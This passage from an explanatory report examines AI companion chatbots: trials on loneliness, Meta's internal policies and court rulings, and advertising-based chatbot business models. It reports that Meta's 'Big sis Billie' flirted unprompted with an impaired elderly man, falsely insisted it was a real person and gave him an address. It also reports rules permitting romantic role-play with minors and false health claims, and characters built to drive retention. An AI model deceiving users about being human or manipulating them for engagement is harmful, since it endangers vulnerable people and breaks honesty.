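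The trial cannot show that heavy use causes loneliness, although commentators often cite that last finding as proof. The researchers randomised the voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes over the four weeks could have had other causes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships overall. Participants with a stronger desire for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. Many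 committed users spend much more than ten minutes a day, so the trial is reassuring mainly about light use.

Companion makers must decide how strongly a chatbot should seek a relationship with its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in trials with 3,532 people, adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less relationship-seeking by measured amounts. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. However, a month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health, even though people showed signs of wanting to continue. A firm comparing these versions could therefore have picked a clear winner by engagement but not by users' well-being.

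In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made a point of seeing friends because they were in a study about giving up AI.

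Companionship can explain little of this result, because 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the chatbot. Small favours like these bring people together, and an assistant can remove the need for them without pretending to be a friend. Companion chatbots might displace more contact, because they offer company as well as help, or less, if their users had fewer people to ask in the first place.

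*Love, Actually?*, a 2026 randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues cited in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (also by Chen and Hiniker), is the most direct test of displacement, and it concerns romance. The trial found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Because the effect appeared only in some groups, whether a companion does harm may depend on who is using it.

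At least one longer trial had a better outcome. De Freitas describes a six-week study of college students in which a companion designed to improve well-being increased users' emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not receive the app. The result suggests that what a companion is designed to do may matter as much as the fact that people talk to it. It also makes it harder to attribute the disappointing results of other trials to chatbots in general.

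### Do lonely people turn to AI, or does AI make them lonely?

Most trials last only a few weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from following people who choose for themselves whether to use a companion. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months later (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

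The second link depended on the measure used. The study measured isolation with a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The study supports the first half of Zuckerberg's argument, that people who lack connection seek it from AI, better than it supports claims that using AI then makes them more or less connected.

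The Gallup study found that 33% of the young people it surveyed had used AI as a companion, and that this group reported more loneliness. This is a correlation from one round of interviews, and Gallup warns that it cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. In 14 of the 16 countries, the samples came from online panels that did not select people at random. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the research.

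The same survey suggests that most young companion users have a close in-person friend. In the typical country, 93% of respondents had one. Even if all of the remaining 7% used a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. Gallup could not determine whether companions add to these users' friendships or take something from them. In most countries, more users rated their relationship with the companion as medium than as high or low, although nearly half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

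### When chatting counts as the cure

If the problem is a shortage of friends, and a persona counts as a friend, then every new persona reduces the shortage and every message is a sign that the product works. The firm would then measure social benefit in almost the same way as it measures engagement. The breadth and depth figures that Meta's engineers tracked, for example, would also count as measures of relief from loneliness.

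One user of the lighthouse keeper might rehearse an apology with it, ring her sister, start seeing her every Thursday and gradually forget about the app. Another might chat with it for an hour every night and drop out of his football team. The first would lower both of Meta's measures, and the second would raise them. A subscription firm would make a similar mistake by counting the first as a lost customer and the second as a loyal one.

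If the problem is loneliness, the firm needs different data. It could ask both groups in an A/B test how lonely they felt and how many people they had seen that week, much as Zhao and colleagues asked their participants. The answers might show that Zuckerberg is right. But the firm has no obvious reason to ask if it already counts the chatbot as one of the user's friends.

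## What do internal documents show about Meta's design choices?

Mark Zuckerberg has publicly defended AI companions by arguing that users know what is good for them. Internal documents show what Meta allowed its companions to do and which warnings it set aside. Most of these documents became public through journalists or through lawyers for the state of New Mexico, which sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children. Both had reasons to pick the most damaging passages, so the documents are good evidence that people at Meta wrote particular things, but weaker evidence of how typical those things were.

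### From celebrity personas to the inbox

In autumn 2023 Meta launched 28 AI characters, many of them linked to famous athletes, rappers and influencers. One, "Billie", had the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner and gave advice as a cheerful older sister. Meta deleted the characters less than a year later and called them a learning experience, according to the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025).

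In July 2024 Meta opened AI Studio, which lets users create characters by customising a Meta template, so the company no longer had to write and promote each persona itself. By August 2025 thousands of characters were available, most of them made by users. Meta still supplied the language model and set the rules about what any character could say, so a single policy decision could affect all of them.

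Meta also put the characters in the direct-message sections of Facebook and Instagram, among chats with friends and family. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that this makes the characters seem more human, because people have learned to treat those sections as personal. Lee left Meta in 2023, so her comment is an expert's opinion about the effect, not an inside account of the decision. The placement also has a commercial advantage, since someone who opens the inbox to answer a friend will see the character there.

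### The 2024 disputes

Through the New Mexico lawsuit, the state's lawyers obtained internal Meta emails and messages, some of which became public on 26 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, they show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

The messages date from early 2024, before AI Studio opened. Safety staff objected that Meta was building companions for romantic and sexual conversation. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to present the policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", with fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. However, a message in the filings reports that he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. The disagreement seems to have been about how strict the limits should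 be.

In March 2024, one employee wrote that staff had pushed for controls that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI team had refused and had attributed the decision to Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a public backlash.

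Meta replied that the attorney general had quoted selectively and given an inaccurate account. The surrounding messages might support this, for example by showing that managers planned to add parental controls later, or that the safety team's proposal would also have blocked harmless conversations. Meta has those messages, so it is well placed to provide such evidence.

The evidence about Zuckerberg is also indirect, because none of these passages is in his own words. The meeting summary is a note-taker's version of what he wanted. The message about parental controls is less direct still, because an employee was repeating what team leaders had attributed to him, and managers sometimes cite the chief executive to end an argument. Clegg's email is stronger evidence, but it shows only that one of Meta's most senior executives saw the risk and put it in writing.

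Horwitz had reported a similar account five months before the filings became public. Two people familiar with the meetings told him that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out companions too cautiously and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. An account from unnamed sources is weak evidence by itself, but the meeting summary supports it. The two may not be fully independent, because the sources may have attended the same meeting.

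Even if the report is accurate, the word "boring" doesn't show which restrictions Zuckerberg had in mind. A chatbot may seem boring because it refuses to help with a murder mystery, which makes no one safer. CharacterFlywheel, Meta's project to train more engaging characters, counted needless refusals as a fault. But a chatbot may also seem boring to a fifteen-year-old because it declines to flirt with them.

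### What the rules allowed

The clearest evidence of what Meta permitted is "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a policy manual of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots used it to decide which replies were acceptable. Horwitz found that the manual allowed romantic role-play with children and gave examples of acceptable replies. Meta's AI products were open to users aged 13 and over.

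Meta confirmed that the manual was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them in August 2025, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The passages may have conflicted with Meta's other policies, but they are unlikely to have been a drafting mistake, because someone wrote examples as well as the rule.

Meta kept other permissive rules. Chatbots could still engage in romantic role-play with adults and give false information. For example, the manual allowed a chatbot to claim that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required information to be accurate. The manual also did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were talking to a real person or proposing to meet in person.

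These rules allowed chatbots to flirt but did not instruct them to. But if users are more likely to answer a flirtatious reply than a friendly one, a firm that selects for engagement in training will favour the flirtatious reply unless its rules forbid it.

### Big sis Billie

When Meta deleted its celebrity personas, it kept a version of Billie on Facebook Messenger. "Big sis Billie" had a new picture but the same opening line, introducing itself as the user's older sister and confidante. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, exchanged messages with it. He was 76, had never fully regained his mental focus after a 2017 stroke, and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood.

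The conversation was about a thousand words long, and Wongbandue's first message was just the letter "T". His daughter told Horwitz that every message from the chatbot after that was flirtatious. The transcript shows that he never asked for romantic role-play. The chatbot told him it had feelings for him beyond those of a sister. When he suggested they wait and meet first, it offered to visit him that weekend, and he proposed visiting it instead. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It assured him it was, and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

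On the evening of 25 March he set off for the station with a suitcase, although his family had tried for hours to stop him. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI, but the labels did not help a confused man who asked it a direct question and received a false answer. A notice at the top of the chat, which the first few replies pushed off the screen, stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, next to the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

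The transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote and explains why he was out, but it can't establish that the conversation caused the fall, which might have happened on any walk in the dark. His daughter believes he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it lets chatbots claim to be people.

A transcript of one conversation also can't show how often Meta's characters behaved this way. Horwitz tested Big sis Billie and other Meta personas four months after the death. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly rejected them, and they often suggested meeting in person and insisted they were real. His tests were informal, but they make a one-off malfunction unlikely.

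Meta created Billie itself, so it cannot blame a user for writing a seductive persona, as firms often can on platforms full of user-made characters. Flirting also contradicts Billie's role as a sister. When several characters behave alike and one of them does so against its own persona, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the language model, its training or the rules that governed it.

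### Project Omni

Wongbandue wrote to Billie first, but Meta was also developing characters that could restart a conversation themselves, through a project called Omni. In July 2025, Business Insider described leaked guidelines for the project. Contractors working through a data-labelling firm helped shape proactive messages that would refer to earlier chats and stay in character. According to the guidelines, the purpose was to improve "re-engagement and user retention".

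A character could send a proactive message only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days. If the person did not answer, the character was not supposed to send another. Suppose a user sends the lighthouse keeper character six messages on Monday, then stops. On Thursday, the character could ask how her job interview went, and the conversation would start again if she replied.

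These limits protect users from pestering, but a firm that cared only about its usage figures might have chosen similar limits. People who have sent five messages are more likely to answer than people who tried a character once, and a character that kept writing to someone who never answered could lead that person to mute the app. The limits also don't account for how vulnerable a user is, and Wongbandue would probably have qualified for a follow-up message.

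Proactive messages suit Meta's business particularly well because a single reply brings the user back into an app that carries advertising. Evidence from the New Mexico trial shows that Meta had known for years that notifications bring users back. In a slide from a May 2020 presentation, arrows lead from "Fewer Notifications" to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. The slide was about Instagram, not chatbots, but a chatbot character's message can also reach the user's phone as a notification.

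Of these documents, the Project Omni guidelines most explicitly link a business goal to a companion's behaviour. They state the goal, describe the behaviour meant to achieve it, and show that Meta paid people to refine that behaviour. Meta defended follow-up messages as a way for people to keep exploring topics that interested them. However, a subscription firm wants to retain users as much as Meta does, so the guidelines are consistent with either revenue model.

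### Teenagers lose access to the characters

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The pause covers users whose stated birth date makes them minors. It also covers users who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction system classifies as teenagers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

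Meta said the pause would last until it had built a new version for teenagers with parental controls. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the new characters will stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies.

The announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, and three days before the New Mexico filings became public. The timing suggests legal pressure mattered. But in October 2025 Meta had already previewed controls that would let parents disable private chats with characters, so it did not act only because of the trials.

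The pause does not appear to have ended, and Meta's later announcements for teenagers concern its assistant. In July 2026 Meta promised to alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their child asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

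Meta has since built or promised the kind of control that staff reportedly asked for in 2024. Technical difficulty is therefore not a convincing reason for the earlier refusal, which may have reflected priorities or deadlines. Despite the pause, a teenager can still ask a general assistant to play a character, and protection then depends on Meta's rules for the assistant.

### What the New Mexico courts decided

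From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million.

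The judge told the jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used the platforms if it had. The jury therefore ruled on what Meta told people and did not decide whether Meta designed its chatbots badly.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard further evidence in May without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right. He ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people. That brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

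The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's 67-page ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), contains little about chatbots. Its main factual finding about them is that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to sexualised use of the chatbots. The judge based this on sworn testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse them. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous account because Meta's lawyers could challenge Levine before the judge accepted his testimony. But it establishes only what the chatbots could do, and the ruling contains no finding about the 2024 disputes or why Meta designed its chatbots as it did.

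Biedscheid found that Meta designed its social media features to maximise engagement, and that these features harm teenagers. Several witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments but could measure long-term value instead. Meta tested its characters in the same way, in trials lasting a week. The findings about motive concern social media, so they make it more plausible that Meta carried its habits over to companions, but they do not prove it.

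Biedscheid found misuse of Meta's chatbots "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He noted that Meta had presented extensive evidence that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet showed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended.

He gave two orders about chatbots:

- Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots.
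- It must prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor.

Both orders require a result and let Meta choose the method. The result is hard to achieve because a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and a filter that caught 99.9% of forbidden conversations would still miss one in a thousand. Meta also has to know which users are under 18, and the judge accepted that age checks are unreliable, especially for younger users.

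The orders don't cover everything in the Content Risk Standards. Meta's chatbots may still flirt with adults, claim to be human and suggest meetings, so the orders would not have protected Wongbandue even if he had lived in New Mexico. Biedscheid also said his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, where Meta has also offered AI characters. He refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms or appoint a child safety monitor because he considered the state's requests too vague. Instead, Meta must report on its compliance every June and December.

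A more general order may affect proactive messages. Meta must stop sending push notifications to users under 18 from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, but the order allows exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from "connected users". If the characters return for teenagers, Meta and the state may have to settle whether a chatbot can be a connected user.

*Meta ordered to pay US state $567M* reports that Meta told AFP it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. It is unclear whether Meta has filed the appeal. Before the ruling, Meta had signalled that it would also appeal the $375 million penalty, and its lawyers had argued that the state's demands would make it impractical to operate in New Mexico, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*. The judge's orders last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts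 a bond.

In October 2026, New Mexico also won a much larger penalty against Meta, $25 billion, in a different case unrelated to chatbots. That judgment concerns misleading statements about Facebook users' data and other company policies, and lawyers expect Meta to argue strongly for a reduction on appeal (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

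### The settlement with other states

On 26 August 2026 Meta announced a settlement of about $18 billion with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. New Mexico and Florida were the only states left out, according to the Free Speech Center. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists new protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including a default two-hour daily limit and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m.

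The list does not mention chatbots. It also exempts direct messages from both limits so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. Meta put its AI characters in direct messages. If it brings them back there for teenagers, chats with them could also be exempt, even at midnight, unless the full terms rule this out.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argued that the settlement does not go as far as what his state had already won. New Mexico's cap of 90 hours a month is looser than the settlement's limit of two hours a day, but parents can lift only the settlement's limit. New Mexico also has an explicit order on romantic chatbots, while the settlement's published list has none. Other states may still act. Whitford and Miller (2026) report in *AI chatbots offer next front for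 US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement.

### Why did Meta make these choices?

Meta's conduct is better documented than its reasons, and some parts of it are better documented than others.

| What Meta reportedly did | Best evidence | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed romantic role-play with children | A company manual that Meta confirmed was genuine | The passages were erroneous, and it removed them |
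| Approved minors' access despite safety warnings | Internal messages in a court filing | The state quoted selectively |
| Rejected parental controls in 2024 | An employee's second-hand account in the same filing | The state quoted selectively |
| Complained that safety limits made chatbots boring | Two unnamed sources | No comment |
| Designed proactive messages to improve retention | Leaked guidelines for contractors | The messages let people continue conversations that interest them |
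| Built social media features that maximise engagement and harm teenagers | A court's finding, drawing on documents and sworn testimony | It disagrees with the ruling and will appeal |

Carelessness explains some of the details well. Probably nobody at Meta decided that Billie should invite a confused man to 123 Main Street, an address the model seems to have made up. A company hurrying to release a new product could also overlook how a chatbot should answer when someone sincerely asks if it is real. But carelessness is a poor explanation for letting minors use romantic companions, because staff had raised that danger in writing. It is also hard to reconcile with a manual that explicitly covered romantic role-play.

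**A belief in adult choice** is the reason given in the meeting summary, and it matches Zuckerberg's public defence of companions a year later. The belief may well be sincere, and it would justify letting adults write romantic scenes with a character they know to be fictional. It does not justify a chatbot that lies about being real, because users cannot choose freely based on a false answer. It also does not explain the refusal of parental controls, which would have given parents a choice.

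Competition would explain the reported impatience. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2024 Meta was trying to catch up. Its chief executive might have seen every refusal by a chatbot as a reason for users to go elsewhere. But rivalry with ChatGPT does not easily explain flirtatious characters, because ChatGPT was a general assistant with restrictions on sexual content. Character.AI and Replika were closer rivals for that kind of product. None of the passages made public from the 2024 disputes mentions a competitor, so this explanation depends on the timing.

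The documents best support revenue as a motive for proactive messages, because the guidelines name retention as the goal. The support is weaker for the romantic characters. Unnamed current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's policies reflected its emphasis on boosting engagement with the chatbots. Lee made a similar argument about the whole industry, linking this emphasis to social media companies' long-standing practice of encouraging use to sell advertising.

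Meta could also have wanted engagement for reasons other than advertising revenue. Its characters carried no ads in 2024, and the company had not yet announced that it would use conversations with its AI to choose ads. Managers launching any new product want people to use it, however the firm earns its money. Advertising does give Meta an additional reason to value each return visit, and two decades of measuring success by usage may have made engagement the natural goal even where nobody had worked out what it would earn.

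Zuckerberg could also have had both motives, sincerely believing in adult choice and finding that belief easier to hold because it favoured a more popular product. It is more useful to ask whether Meta would have accepted a safer rule that made its characters less popular. An A/B test of flirtatious and restrained characters, along with a record of how managers acted on the result, would come close to answering that. Meta had the tools to run such a test, but none appears in the documents made public so far.

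## What changes when conversations are used to sell advertising?

Companies use chatbot conversations to sell advertising in different ways, and each way rewards a different kind of conversation. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and advertisements they see elsewhere in its apps. In February 2026, OpenAI began placing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. Other companies sell, or plan to sell, advertising space inside the answers.

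| Arrangement | Examples | What earns the firm more |
|---|---|---|
| Chats inform advertisements shown elsewhere | Meta AI | Users who reveal what they might buy |
| Advertisements appear beside the chat | ChatGPT, HiWaifu | More frequent or longer chats if advertisers pay per view, and more chats about shopping if they pay per click |
| Advertisers pay for content inside a reply | Google's AI answers in Search, and xAI's plans for Grok | Replies that turn to products and persuade people to buy them |

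Suppose a user tells the lighthouse keeper character, "I should go to bed." A firm that uses chats to target advertising would gain from asking about the user's plans, as in "Before you go, where will you walk this weekend?" A firm that shows an advertisement every few messages would gain from any reply that keeps the user writing. A firm that sells advertising space inside replies could have the keeper recommend a brand of cocoa.

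### What Meta announced

Meta (2025) said the policy covers typed and spoken exchanges with its "generative AI features". That phrase is broad enough to include the AI characters, although Meta's examples involve only its assistant, Meta AI.

Meta promises not to base advertisements on conversations about health, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. Under the same policy, Meta also uses conversations to personalise posts and reels, but the promise mentions only advertisements. It also refers only to conversations with Meta's assistant, Meta AI, so it is unclear from the announcement whether conversations with Meta's AI characters get the same protection.

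The policy applies in "most regions". *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), a guide checked against the companies' help pages, lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as exceptions. Elsewhere, users can adjust which advertisements and posts they see, but no setting stops Meta from using their chats. However, if users have not linked WhatsApp to their other accounts through Meta's Accounts Center, their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI do not affect what they see on Facebook or Instagram.

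### A chat about hiking and a chat about loneliness

Suppose one user tells Meta AI, "I want to start hiking," and another writes, "I've been lonely since I moved to Denver. I used to sing in a choir." The first case is well documented because Meta's announcement uses hiking as its example, but the second requires some guesswork.

| Question | Hiking | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Can the chat influence advertisements? | Yes (documented) | Probably, unless Meta classifies it as a chat about health (inference) |
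| What could Meta learn? | An interest in hiking (documented) | A recent move, an interest in singing, and perhaps the loneliness itself (inference) |
| What might the user see advertised? | Hiking boots (documented) | Furniture, singing lessons or a dating app (inference) |
| What else might appear in the feed? | Hiking groups and friends' posts about trails (documented) | Local choirs, or more videos about being alone (inference) |

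Loneliness is not on Meta's list of excluded topics. The health exclusion would be more likely to cover a mention of depression, but many lonely people describe their situation without medical terms. Even if Meta excluded mentions of loneliness, it could still use the details about the move and the choir, which are ordinary commercial information.

If a user in Denver tells a chatbot that they are lonely, a recommendation for a local choir might help them more than another hour with the chatbot. But the same remark could also bring advertisements timed for a moment when they are more likely to spend money for comfort. Meta has not explained how it converts a conversation into an advertising signal, how long the signal lasts or how much it affects which advertisement appears.

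The financial incentive depends on how much the chats improve ad targeting. Suppose a user's feed earns Meta $10 a month, and information from chats raises that by 2%. The extra 20 cents is as much as 200 minutes of chat would earn at the $0.001 a minute assumed in the earlier advertising example. A single remark about leaking boots could therefore be worth more than an evening of conversation, because it suggests what the user might buy.

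Once a user has mentioned needing boots, further talk about them would add little to what Meta already knows. Selling advertising therefore favours a companion that asks about many parts of someone's life over one that simply talks for a long time. Some intimate conversations, such as a detailed account of an argument with a sister, might have no commercial use, but a user who trusts the companion enough to have them may also mention a wedding, a new job or a baby.

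No public document shows Meta training its characters to ask commercially useful questions. The fifteen versions described in the CharacterFlywheel paper predate the policy, and the engineers trained them to be engaging. An engaging character might still gather commercially useful information, since asking people about themselves is a good way to keep them talking.

### The objections from 36 organisations

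On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and children's organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to suspend the policy before it took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published their appeal as *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025).

The organisations based part of their case on a 2020 FTC order against Facebook, which requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified practice that uses consumer data, document its safeguards and keep records for the FTC or an independent assessor. They argued that using chats for advertising is clearly such a practice, and asked the FTC to confirm publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's assessment.

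They also argue that the policy is deceptive and unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal law against such business practices. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 but did not announce until October 2025 that it would use conversations for advertising. People who confided in a chatbot during those two years had reason to think their conversations would not be used to sell them things. The harms the letter lists include lost privacy, discrimination through profiling and fear of speaking freely.

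The argument about the 2020 order is the easiest to test, because the FTC can demand the risk assessment and read it. The charge of deception is harder to prove, because Meta announced the change eleven weeks in advance and notified users in its apps and by email. The organisations object that most people don't read company blogs, and that the notice gave users no real choice. Their argument about unfairness depends partly on whether people can reasonably avoid the harm. People can avoid the targeting only by not using Meta's AI.

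The organisations wanted an opt-in requirement for adults and a complete ban on making money from minors' data. They also asked the FTC to finish a 2023 proposal that would have barred Meta from most uses of minors' data.

Before the letter appeared, Meta had already answered privacy concerns in general terms by pointing to existing tools, including a setting that lets people "reset or correct an AI" (Fortune, 2025). That setting may change what a chatbot remembers, but it does not let people opt out of advertising. Fortune also reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money through advertisements or subscriptions.

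The policy went ahead, and Zoltan found that American users still had no setting to turn it off in December 2026. In November 2026, a working group of Japan's communications ministry published its findings on how Google, LY Corporation, Meta and TikTok handle user data. The group confirmed that Meta uses Meta AI's chats with people aged 18 and over for advertising, according to a news report, 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). The age limit meets part of the organisations' demand about minors, at least in Japan.

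American states are also investigating a newer Meta product, an AI agent called Muse, over reports that it profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances (MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026)). The reports do not show that Meta used the exposed data for advertising.

### Advertisements below ChatGPT's answers

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). The Information reported that OpenAI later explored advertisements within or beside ChatGPT's replies (summarised in Search Engine Land, *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships*). In December 2025 other reports suggested that its models might prioritise sponsored content in their answers (PPC Land).

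OpenAI chose a more cautious design. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026), it promises that advertisements will be clearly labelled and will not influence answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also states that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans remained free of advertisements. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it predicts are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). From 24 August the advertisements also ran in 31 European countries, and by 21 October they had reached 89 countries. In early December the company's finance chief put advertising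 revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That rate may fall after the holidays.

If OpenAI's system classifies a late-night conversation about loneliness as mental health, a sensitive topic, the conversation carries no advertisements and costs the company money. OpenAI then has less reason to prolong it than a firm that advertises beside every chat. But where personalisation is on, past chats can influence later advertisements, so the remark about the choir might still affect which advertisement appears when the user asks for weekend plans. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI initially selects advertisements using only the current chat, the user's general location and their language.

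### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses advertisements for ChatGPT. Software converts the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible advertisements. A language model trained by OpenAI for this task then uses the chat to propose candidates. Further checks remove those that are irrelevant, ineligible or over budget, and an auction picks the winner and sets the price. The advertisement appears below the reply with a short, neutral introduction written by another model.

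OpenAI keeps the models, code and services for advertising separate from those that write the answer. If the advertising system fails, the user still gets a reply.

OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the standard version, the software ranks each advertisement by its bid and relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

> Rank = bid × relevance
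>
> Price = runner-up's rank ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose someone asks about mountain paths. A boot maker bids $4 a click and has a relevance score of 0.9, while an insurer bids $5 and scores 0.6. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the boot maker 3.6 and the insurer 3.0, so the boot maker wins. If the user clicks, it pays $3.33, the bid at which it would have tied with the insurer. OpenAI's exact formula may differ, but any auction that weights bids by relevance lets a more relevant advertisement beat a higher bid.

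When ads launched on ChatGPT, advertisers paid for views. By late March, some could buy a thousand views for $15, a quarter of the launch price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI now also sells clicks, and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $15 per thousand views, a $3 click earns OpenAI the same as 200 views.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. This weakens the link between revenue and time spent in conversation. Two minutes of conversation about running shoes may earn several dollars from a pay-per-click campaign, while an hour with a user who doesn't want to buy anything earns nothing.

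Advertising ties a platform's revenue more closely to shopping. An OpenAI executive estimated that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent" (EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*). OpenAI could therefore earn more by getting the other 80% to talk about things they might buy, even if nobody spent more time in the app.

Total use still matters. OpenAI has signed deals with the advertising technology firms Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to three people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. By filling that space, OpenAI can make money from more of its conversations.

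A company can also keep the promise about time spent while trying to increase the number of people who return each day, which was the goal of OpenAI's "code orange" in October 2025. Under such a promise, a companion chatbot could let the user go to bed without trying to prolong the conversation, but still send a cheerful message every morning to bring them back.

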